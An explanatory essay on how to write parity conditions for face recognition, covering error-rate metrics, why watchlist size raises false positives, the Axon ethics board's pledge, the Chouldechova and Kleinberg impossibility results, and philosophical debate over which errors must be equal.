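# Setting deployment thresholds when fairness criteria conflict: face recognition and frontier AI

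## Face matching, its two kinds of error, and the promise to wait for equal performance

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. It unlocks phones and opens border gates, and police forces use it to identify suspects and to look for wanted people in crowds. Most algorithms make mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others. From 2018 onwards, campaigners, advisory bodies and companies argued about how to respond. One answer was that nobody should use the technology until it performs equally well for everyone. This kind of rule is a parity condition. Developers of the most powerful AI models have since made similar promises to hold a model back until particular safeguards are in place.

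Whether a system meets a parity condition depends on what one counts, so the counting comes first.

### From two photographs to a decision

The software first locates the face in each picture. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or template. Developers train the network on labelled photographs so that pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. The software compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system reports that the two faces belong to the same person. The network extracts identity information from faces that were usually absent from its training data, rather than learning to pick out particular people, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka explained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019).

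A similarity score is not a probability, and its scale varies by developer. Some use a scale from 0 to 1 and others a scale from 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. A threshold therefore has meaning only for one algorithm, and often only for one version of it. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who leads much of this testing at NIST, said that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy". Many owners use the threshold their supplier recommends.

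Same-person pairs should all score higher than different-person pairs, but the two ranges overlap. Blur, bad lighting or ten years of ageing lower the score of a same-person pair, while twins, siblings and lookalikes can score high. Any threshold the owner chooses will therefore misclassify some pairs.

The consequences of an error depend on how face matching is used. In one-to-one verification, a border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Almost all travellers are who they claim to be. A wrongful rejection usually means the traveller has to try again, while a wrongful acceptance lets an impostor through.

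In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a picture from a crime scene with a database (a "gallery") of, for example, custody photographs. Many such searches use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a human examiner looks through them. A search for someone who is not in the database also returns 50 faces, all of them wrong, so the false positive rate is 100% by design. Grother and colleagues point out that differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives are then immaterial, and that the outcome depends on the examiner. Other searches apply a threshold and return only the candidates above it.

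Live scanning compares every passer-by with a watchlist. NIST describes such systems as handling tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of whom are on the list. The people at risk from a false match are bystanders who never asked to be recognised.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and ten of them are on a watchlist of 1,000 faces. The base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, is 0.1%.

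The system correctly reports nine of the ten listed people, so its true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 90%. It also wrongly reports ten of the 9,990 unlisted people, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 0.1%. Nine of the 19 alerts are therefore correct, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 47%. An officer who acts on an alert is slightly more likely to stop the wrong person than the right one, even though the system wrongly reports only about one in a thousand unlisted people.

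Two further rates count pairs of photographs instead of people. The 9,990 bystanders, each compared with 1,000 faces, make almost ten million different-person pairs. Ten of those pairs reached the threshold, so the false match rate (FMR) is about one in a million. The ten listed people make ten same-person pairs, and one scored below the threshold, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 10%. Verification systems use FMR and FNMR directly because each transaction is a single comparison.

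Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The system was right about 9,989 of 10,000 people, or 99.89%, but a system that flagged no one would have been right about 9,990.

Raising the threshold removes false matches and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. With invented counts for the same crowd, the trade looks like this:

| Match threshold | Listed people found (of 10) | Bystanders wrongly reported (of 9,990) | TPIR | FPIR | PPV |
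|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 100 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| Middle | 9 | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Higher | 7 | 1 | 70% | 0.01% | 88% |

PPV also depends on the base rate. If 100 listed people had walked past instead of ten, the same software with the same error rates would have produced about 90 correct alerts and ten false ones at the middle setting, for a PPV of 90%.

A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition on members of the US Congress, and it matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. People of colour were over-represented among the 28. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when the documentation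 recommended 99% for police work, and the ACLU replied that a product with inaccurate defaults and little guidance was dangerous in itself.

Better algorithms ease the trade-off between the two kinds of error but don't eliminate it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, as of March 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed about one in 500 genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Mugshots are posed and evenly lit. Surveillance footage is much harder to match, and nobody has large enough labelled collections of it to measure performance properly.

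### Why a bigger database means more false positives

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, and for a phone it is. A search, though, gives the wrong face many chances. If the system compares one photograph with N others, and each comparison independently goes wrong with probability FMR, then the search avoids a false positive only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold:

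FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

FPIR is very nearly N × FMR when FMR is far below 1/N, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out. At an FMR of one in a million, a watchlist of 1,000 faces gives an FPIR of 0.1%, and a watchlist of 10,000 gives 1%. For larger watchlists, FPIR grows more slowly than N because a search that returns several false matches still counts as one false positive. A watchlist of 100,000 faces gives 9.5%, and one of a million gives 63%. A police force that enlarges its watchlist without raising the threshold should expect more false alarms. If it raises the threshold to compensate, it will miss more of the people it is looking for.

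The makeup of the database matters as well as its size. False matches happen mostly between people of similar age, sex and ancestry, so a person's risk depends on how many similar faces the gallery holds. For group i, the approximation becomes a sum over every group j in the gallery:

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

Here n_j is the number of faces from group j, and FMR_ij is the rate at which people from groups i and j falsely match. In a toy example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in ten million, and women and men never falsely match each other. A woman who is not in the gallery then has about a 20% chance of a false positive (18% by the exact formula), and a man who is not in the gallery has a 0.8% chance. The hundredfold gap in FMR shrinks to a 25-fold gap in FPIR entirely because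 the gallery holds four times as many men as women.

By the same arithmetic, if every group has the same false match rate within the group and there are no false matches between groups, the group with the most faces on the watchlist will still have the most false positives. Amazon made a related point against the ACLU, arguing that a mugshot gallery with a disproportionate number of people of colour would by itself produce more false matches for members of Congress of colour. So an FPIR that is equal across groups on one database may well be unequal on another, even with the same software and threshold.

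These formulas hold for algorithms that search by making N separate comparisons. Most do, but NIST notes a significant minority that do not. Some of these keep FPIR roughly flat as the gallery grows, which reduces the differences between groups. The only way to learn the false positive rate for these algorithms is to run real searches and count the false positives.

### Where the demand for equal performance came from

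*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made unequal performance a public issue. It tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from one photograph, and found them much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. These programs are not face recognition. They classify a single face instead of comparing two, so they have no false match rate. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited the study as evidence against face recognition, but they granted that it was a fair warning that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that developers differ a great deal.

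In April 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to the new ethics board of Axon, an American company that sells body cameras to police. Upturn's *Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board on Face Recognition and Body-Worn Cameras* argued that accuracy would probably always differ by race and gender, that errors by armed officers could kill, and that no safeguard could make real-time recognition on body cameras acceptable. On that view, waiting for equal performance would not justify deployment.

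In its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and that at the least nobody should deploy it until it "performs equally well across races, ethnicities, genders, and other identity groups". The board also required far greater accuracy. Once the technology met both conditions, the board would return to the question of whether such use could ever be ethical. Axon accepted the recommendation. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quotes the company's statement that it would not commercialise face matching on its cameras "at this time". The digital-rights group EFF remarked that this left open the possibility of doing so later.

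Six months later NIST published the missing measurements. Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found differences between groups in most of them. False positive rates often varied by factors of 10 to 100, and false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. Some algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives. Privacy SOS, a blog of the ACLU of Massachusetts, argued that the results justified a pause on government use.

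The calls grew louder in 2020. In January, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match, and the killing of George Floyd in May set off months of protest about race and policing. In June, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law regulated it. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for legislation, not for tests to show equal performance. Stanford HAI's *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) backed a moratorium on government and police adoption until better testing existed.

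### What "equally well" leaves open

None of these texts gives a tester something to check. The Axon AI Ethics Board asked for technology that "performs equally well", and later in the same report for "something approaching parity". The first phrase allows no gap between groups, while the second allows a gap of unstated size. Privacy SOS objected to technology that is "inherently biased against large majorities of the population", without saying which kind of error it meant or how large a difference counts as bias. Stanford HAI wanted the pause to last "while a more responsible testing framework is developed", but didn't say what result would count as a pass.

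Of the three, the Axon board came closest to a definition. It rejected "accuracy" in favour of false positive and false negative rates, and said that the acceptable balance between them depends on the use. In a search for a missing person with dementia, one might accept extra false matches to avoid a miss. With a most-wanted list, a false match could prime an officer for a confrontation with an innocent person. But the board never said which of the two rates has to be equal across groups.

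The omission matters because the two error rates can favor different groups. Most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so if an algorithm generally gives higher scores to pairs of faces from one group, that group gets more false matches and fewer misses. Grother and colleagues cite a case in which the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators ran four verification algorithms on American mugshots. The algorithms had a higher false match rate and a lower miss rate for African Americans than for white people. An official told to wait until they "perform equally well" would not know which error rate has to be equal.

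The official also would not know how small the gap has to be. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that the tolerable degree of difference "has never been formally specified in any biometric application". Whoever writes a parity condition must therefore specify which error rate has to be equal and which photographs, database and threshold will be used to measure it. They must also say what evidence would show equality and who has the authority to decide that the wait is over.

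## Why the parity criteria cannot all be met at once

When groups differ in base rate, no real live-scanning system can have the same TPIR, the same FPIR and the same PPV for every group, so a parity condition cannot require all three. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and became well known through an argument about a score used in American courts.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, is a score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded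 that the score was biased against Black people.

Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. About the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

ProPublica had compared false positive and false negative rates, and Northpointe had compared PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had described the data correctly. PPV was about equal for Black and white defendants at any "high risk" cut-off of 4 or above, but the error rates were far apart. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but the gap persisted at the higher one they preferred. Chouldechova then proved that the error rates had to differ if PPV was equal, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white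 defendants.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to educational and employment testing in the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists showed that several definitions of a fair test then in circulation could not all be satisfied at once.

### Chouldechova's identity, step by step

In a group of N people, a share p (the base rate) are positive, meaning that they have the property the system looks for. In court, that property is future reoffending. For a live scanning system, it is being on the watchlist. The false positive rate (FPR) is then the FPIR, and the false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPIR, the share of listed people the system misses.

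The system correctly flags the positives it does not miss, and wrongly flags some of the negatives:

True positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

False positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Dividing the second line by the first gives the number of false positives for each true one:

False ÷ true = (1 − p) × FPR ÷ [p × (1 − FNR)]

PPV gives the same ratio by another route. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, a share 1 − PPV are wrong, so:

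False ÷ true = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR yields Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The crowd of 10,000 described earlier, with ten listed people, nine true alerts and ten false ones, satisfies this equation. The right-hand side is 10/9,990 × 10/9 × 0.9 = 10/9,990, which is the FPIR of about 0.1%.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are identical for both, so their false positive rates must have the same ratio as their odds of being positive, p/(1 − p). In the COMPAS data, those odds were 51/49 for Black defendants and 39/61 for white defendants. Equal PPV and FNR would therefore require the false positive rate for Black defendants to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

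The criteria can all be met in two cases. If the base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears. If PPV is 100% in both groups, the middle factor is zero, so both false positive rates are zero. A perfect predictor satisfies this second condition, and so does a system that misses people but never raises a false alarm.

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, points out that the algebra applies equally to human judgement and adds another intuitive criterion that conflicts with the rest, the number of people flagged for each person who is truly positive. COMPAS rated 58.8% of Black defendants high risk when 51.4% reoffended, and 34.8% of white defendants high risk when 39.3% reoffended. By that measure it was too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants, even though PPV was roughly equal for the two groups.

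### The version for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a counterpart for systems that output a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% are positive, and likewise for every other score.
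- Balance for the positive class: people who are positive have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score satisfies all three, but such a score doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions hold to within a small error, prediction must be close to perfect or the base rates close to equal.

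Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. Let x be the average score of a group's negatives, and let y be the average amount by which its positives fall short of a score of 1. A perfect predictor has x = y = 0. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

p × (1 − y) + (1 − p) × x = p

This simplifies to y = x × (1 − p)/p. Suppose the negatives' average score, x, is 0.1 in both groups. In a group with a base rate, p, of 50%, y is 0.1 and the positives average 0.9. In a group with a base rate of 25%, y is 0.3 and the positives average 0.7. On a graph of y against x, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, and the slope depends on the base rate. The lines for groups with different base rates therefore meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect.

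In the same picture, someone who insists on calibration can still equalise one kind of error by picking a point on each line with, for example, the same x. Pleiss and colleagues found serious drawbacks to doing this. If the scores are already as good as the data allow, the only way to equalise is to make them worse for the better-served group, which the researchers did by withholding information about randomly chosen people. In a test on income prediction, they equalised the false negative rate between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. On COMPAS they could not equalise the false positive rate, because matching the rate for Black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was less informative than giving them all the same number. If both kinds of error must be equal, the impossibility theorem applies again. Pleiss and colleagues advised choosing either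 calibration or equal error rates instead of pursuing a weaker form of both.

Later work has found some ways around the theorem by changing its requirements. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that scores can stay calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions made from them have equal error rates. The paper's own model also lets people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Neither approach helps much with face recognition alerts, because similarity scores are not probabilities and an officer who receives an alert needs to know how often alerts are right. Separating the score from the decision does not equalise the decision's PPV, so Chouldechova's version of the theorem is the relevant one for live scanning.

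### A watchlist with equal error rates

Suppose a system has a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 0.017% for both of two groups. One in 1,000 passers-by from group A is on the watchlist, and one in 10,000 from group B. For every 100,000 people from each group who walk past the camera, the expected counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 89 | 8.9 |
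| False alerts | 17 | 17 |
| PPV | 84% | 34% |

An unlisted person runs the same risk of a false alert in either group, about one in 5,900. But the alerts an officer receives are wrong about one time in six for group A and about two times in three for group B.

To raise group B's PPV to 84% at the same TPIR, the system would have to cut the group's FPIR about tenfold, to 0.0017%. Officers could then trust alerts equally for both groups, but an unlisted person from group A would be ten times as likely to set one off as an unlisted person from group B. Finding more of the listed people in group B would barely help, since B's PPV would rise only to 37% even if the system caught all ten.

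The size of the PPV gap depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past the camera. A police force could change the gap by moving the camera to another street or adding a few hundred names to the list, even if the software stayed the same. A laboratory test that measures only FPIR and TPIR therefore cannot show that PPV will be equal across groups on the street.

### What a better algorithm changes

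The conflict between equal error rates and equal PPV is a logical conflict, since it follows from how the rates are defined. Improving the algorithm makes it smaller without removing it. Here is the same example with the TPIR held at 89% and the FPIR cut for both groups:

| FPIR, both groups | PPV, group A | PPV, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017% | 84% | 34% | 50 points |
| 0.0017% | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
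| 0.00017% | 99.8% | 98% | 1.7 points |

In every row, group B has ten times as many false alerts per true alert as group A. This difference matters less to an officer in the bottom row, where false alerts are so rare that almost any alert is worth acting on. Even there, the two PPVs would be exactly equal only if there were no false alerts.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a general statement of this kind for probability scores that are calibrated over the population as a whole. They add up the miscalibration within groups and the imbalances across groups, each with a suitable weight, and show that the total equals

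mean squared error × [P(group A | positive) − P(group A | negative)]

They call this total the unfairness budget. The part in brackets describes the population, so a developer can reduce only the error. In the watchlist example, with equally large groups, group A makes up 91% of listed people and 50% of unlisted people, so the bracket is 0.41. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged moves unfairness from one criterion to another, and a fix that lowers accuracy increases the total.

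Results on the COMPAS data matched the formula. When Elzayn and Goldin gave their models more information about each defendant, accuracy rose and the total shrank. When they penalised a model for one of the imbalances, that imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and the total rose. They also derive a version for yes-or-no decisions, in which gaps in PPV and gaps in error rates count toward the same total. Because the terms can be positive or negative, a gap that hurts one group can cancel a gap that hurts the other, so a small total does not by itself show that each gap is small.

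### The conflict that engineering can reduce

Without the PPV requirement, the condition is only that groups have equal FPIR and equal TPIR. Chouldechova's identity allows this even when base rates differ widely, as they did in the watchlist example. Most real systems would still fail the condition because of how they score faces.

The mugshot tests described earlier showed that a single threshold can give one group more false matches and fewer misses. Raising the threshold reduces that group's false matches but adds misses in the other group, which already had more of them. The operator has to equalize two error rates across the groups by adjusting one number. This is an engineering conflict because it comes from how scores are distributed in each group, which a better algorithm or better photographs can change.

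*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates both conflicts with a calibrated risk score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With a single threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. PPV is fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the second group alone almost removes the engineering conflict, because that group's false positive rate becomes 26.9% and its false negative rate 26.6%, close to the first group's rates. The logical conflict remains, since by Chouldechova's identity the second group's PPV falls to about 54%, compared with 73.1% for the first.

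The score distributions in that example differ because the base rates differ. In face recognition, the differences come from the algorithm and the photographs, so developers can reduce them. Some algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests had no detectable gap in false positives, which suggests that this is possible.

Separate thresholds, even where an operator may lawfully use them, solve the problem only if one group's scores match the other's except for an upward shift. If the algorithm distinguishes listed from unlisted people less well in one group, perhaps because the cameras expose their faces badly, that group has a lower TPIR at every FPIR. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) expresses this with ROC curves. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves, and adjusting the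 system's decisions after the fact cannot take the group above its curve. If one group's curve lies below the other's, the operator can equalise both error rates only by making the system worse for the better-served group or by using a system that works better for the other group.

A supplier whose product fails a parity test can validly cite the impossibility theorems if the complaint is that equal error rates have left PPV unequal, but not if the complaint is that one group has both more false alerts and more misses. Nothing in the mathematics requires that second disparity. Miconi makes the general point that the incompatibility "should not be used as a cover for obvious injustices".

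### How near to equal a system can get

The theorems rule out exact equality, but most people who write a parity condition would accept approximate equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how far the criteria must be relaxed before they can all be met. They let the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV each differ between two groups by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentage points. They then counted, in steps of one percentage point, the combinations of rates that satisfied Chouldechova's identity for both groups. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all of them at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, solutions existed when the base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20.

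In real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes, only three of 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race had no solution. Low base rates made solutions harder to find than the size of the gap between groups alone would suggest. One Ukrainian exam outcome, with base rates of 4.3% for women and 10.7% for men, had no solution. Long commutes in New York had many solutions, even though the gap was wider, with base rates ranging from 49% to 69% across racial groups.

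This is encouraging, but the researchers knew everyone's true outcome while they searched for a list of people that would satisfy the criteria. A system in use has no access to those outcomes. Jiang and Dobriban make this objection, and in their own experiments they adjust the decisions of trained classifiers, partly at random. They aim to meet four criteria at once, each within 5 percentage points: equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal PPV, and equal shares of each group flagged.

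On COMPAS data, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. A rule that predicted nobody would reoffend would have been right about 53% of the time on ProPublica's figures, so the adjustment removed roughly half of the score's advantage over that rule. On US census data, where the task was to predict income for five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. The PPV gap was 7 points on both datasets. Jiang and Dobriban counted this as meeting the 5-point limit because it lay within two standard deviations over 50 runs, a generous reading that a regulator might not accept.

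Meanwhile, the gap between groups widened on a measure outside the four criteria, the false omission rate, which is the share of people the system clears who are in fact positive. The gap grew from 3 points to 15 on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 on the census data. When Jiang and Dobriban added this measure to the list, they had to drop two other criteria and widen the tolerance to 10 points, and accuracy on the census data still fell to 57%. Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a system that satisfies any finite list of criteria will violate some criterion not on the list.

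An operator can also give priority to PPV. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes how to keep PPV and the false omission rate equal across groups and then minimize the remaining gap in error rates. If the scores' calibration is off by at most 2 percentage points, the groups' PPVs differ by at most 4 points.

None of these results applies directly to a watchlist. The lowest base rate that Bell and colleagues modelled was 1%, which is ten times group A's rate in the example above and a hundred times group B's. A tolerance in percentage points also permits much larger relative differences when rates are this low. If group A's FPIR is 0.017%, a 5-point tolerance would allow group B an FPIR of about 5%, nearly 300 times higher. That is about 5,000 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by instead of 17.

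The remedy that equalised PPV would meet the same tolerance, if the developer could achieve it. It cuts group B's FPIR to 0.0017% and keeps the TPIR at 89% for both groups, so the PPVs are equal and the FPIRs differ by 0.015 of a percentage point. All three criteria hold to within 5 percentage points, so Bell and colleagues would class the system as approximately fair. But an unlisted person from group A is still ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from group B, so the system would fail a tolerance written as a ratio, such as "no more than twice".

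## Deciding which errors must be equal

Equal FPIR, TPIR and PPV cannot all hold, so whoever writes a parity condition for live scanning has to choose among them. The choice should rest on the intended use, and in particular on whom each error harms, because the algebra gives no reason to prefer one criterion. The writer should list those people first and then pick the criterion that measures their risk.

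### Who pays for each error

A traveller who is falsely rejected at a passport gate faces a wait, a manual check and perhaps some awkward questions. FNMR measures the risk of false rejection, so it is the rate to equalise. The share of rejections that are correct, a counterpart of PPV, would be a poor substitute. Suppose that 100,000 travellers from each of two groups use the gate, that ten in each group are impostors, and that the gate catches them all. If it also rejects 1% of genuine travellers from one group and 3% from the other, the share of rejections that are wrong is 99.0% for the first group and 99.7% for the second. These shares are almost equal, even though the gate rejects genuine travellers from the second group three times as often.

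A false acceptance harms the public and the owner of the passport that the impostor carries. If FMR is higher for one group, impostors can more easily use passports stolen from its members. Few travellers will have their passports misused this way, so capping FMR for every group matters more than making it exactly equal.

In a retrospective search, the innocent person at risk is in the database and usually doesn't know about the search. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after software matched him to a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

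FPIR is a poor measure of this risk because it counts the searches that go wrong, not the people they go wrong for. A person from group i needs to know how often searches for other people will return their photograph. If police run s_j searches a year for suspects from group j, the expected number of false matches for that person is:

Σ_j FMR_ij × s_j

Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million between people in the same group and zero between people in different groups, and police run 50,000 searches a year for suspects from group A and 5,000 for suspects from group B. Each person from group A in the database can then expect 0.05 false matches a year, and each person from group B 0.005. Equal FMRs are the right requirement for the software. The remaining tenfold gap comes from whom the police search for, which only the police can change.

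For searches that return a fixed number of candidates, the tester has to compare how often the whole process, including the examiner and the detective, singles out an innocent person from each group. This comparison is still necessary when people review the results. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often more accurate than people, and that it makes its mistakes on hard cases which people may also get wrong.

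In live scanning, passers-by bear the false alerts, and FPIR measures their risk each time they pass the camera. Unequal detection affects people on the watchlist, and comparing TPIR across groups reveals it. If the system finds 90% of listed people from one group and 60% from another, two people wanted for the same offence can have different chances of arrest because of their group. When the list contains missing children, those in the group with the lower TPIR get less protection.

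Equal FPIR doesn't equalise the burden if some people pass cameras more often than others. At the FPIR of 0.017% in the earlier watchlist example, there will be about one false alert a year for every 12 commuters who pass a camera 500 times a year, and one for every 1,200 visitors who pass it five times. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid deployed face recognition mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and its staff confronted and sometimes expelled customers after bad matches. Federal regulators, who banned the company from using the technology in stores for five years, also noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, so customers there faced more errors per scan as well as more scanning.

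### The case against equal error rates

All of this assumes that people have a legitimate complaint when their group suffers more errors. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines giving everyone a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, then assigning people at random to one of two rooms. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads if the chance exceeds 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

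Room A holds 12 people with a 75% coin and eight with a 12.5% coin. Room B holds ten people with a 60% coin and ten with a 40% coin. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The error rates still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

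The forecaster makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. Since nobody has treated anyone unfairly, Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equality on any of these measures. Of 11 criteria in the literature, his argument rules out all except calibration within groups.

Hedden's argument counts against equal PPV as well as equal error rates, so a supplier cannot cite it to defend equal PPV as the true standard. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges even calibration, arguing that people do not take a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to entail unfair bias.

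Hedden grants that rooms are unlike races, which have histories of oppression and shape people's lives, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. A reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary argues that the coin case does not apply to most automated decision systems in use. The case fits face recognition badly because no forecaster could improve on the coin's label, whereas whether a passer-by is on the watchlist is already a fact, and a better algorithm would get it right more often. Hedden counts treatment as unfair in virtue of group membership only if that membership causes or explains the treatment. Room membership does neither in the coin case, but if software confuses women with one another because its developer trained it mostly on men, sex helps to explain the error.

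In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues more directly against requiring equal false positive rates. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and ten that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the A-worthy papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

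Filbert, who wrote one of the four papers, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have applied the same standard to his paper in section 1. Being in the other group would not have helped Filbert, so he has no grounds to complain about how the teacher treats his group.

Equal false positive rates can also hurt the people reformers want to help. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in the COMPAS data have a higher base rate of rearrest, so equalising false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for them, and fewer of them would get the money.

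Filbert's case does not carry over to face recognition. An unlisted person whose group has ten times the FPIR of another would be safer with a face from the other group, and so has the preference that Filbert lacks. Patty and Penn (2023) formalize this link between error rates and preferences in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, giving conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, an economist's term for an arrangement in which nobody would rather swap places with someone else.

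A gap that comes from the software is also unfair by Long's own standard. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. Long calls it unfair to detain everyone who scores 8, because a Black defendant with that score is twice as likely to be detained by mistake. A match threshold has the same defect if a given similarity score is weaker evidence of a match for one group than for another.

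### The same evidence before acting

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to the consequences of error-rate parity. In diabetes screening, a clinic whose patient groups differ in risk could equalise false positives only by testing some people who don't need it or skipping some who do. In college admissions, they show that several popular fairness criteria produce a less diverse and less well-prepared class than the college could have had. As an alternative, Goel, a co-author, suggested in a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that it is often preferable to treat people of similar risk similarly, which in practice means using one risk threshold for everybody.

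Long gives a formula for where the threshold belongs. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the values of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives), it is worth acting when the probability that the person is positive exceeds:

(TN − FP) ÷ (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If a missed suspect does four times as much harm as a wrongful stop, and correct decisions do none, officers should act when an alert has more than a 20% chance of being right. If a wrongful stop does four times as much harm as a missed suspect, they should wait for 80%. The threshold is the same for every group unless errors harm one group more. Long thinks pretrial detention may well do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining those defendants.

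With calibrated scores, one threshold of risk means one cut-off for every defendant. This isn't true of face recognition in the watchlist example, where officers who wanted equally strong evidence before every stop would need a higher match threshold for group B. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) concludes that American law does not let an algorithm use different cut-offs for Black and white people. Even where the law allows different cut-offs, these would give unlisted people from group A a much higher risk of a false alert than those from group B.

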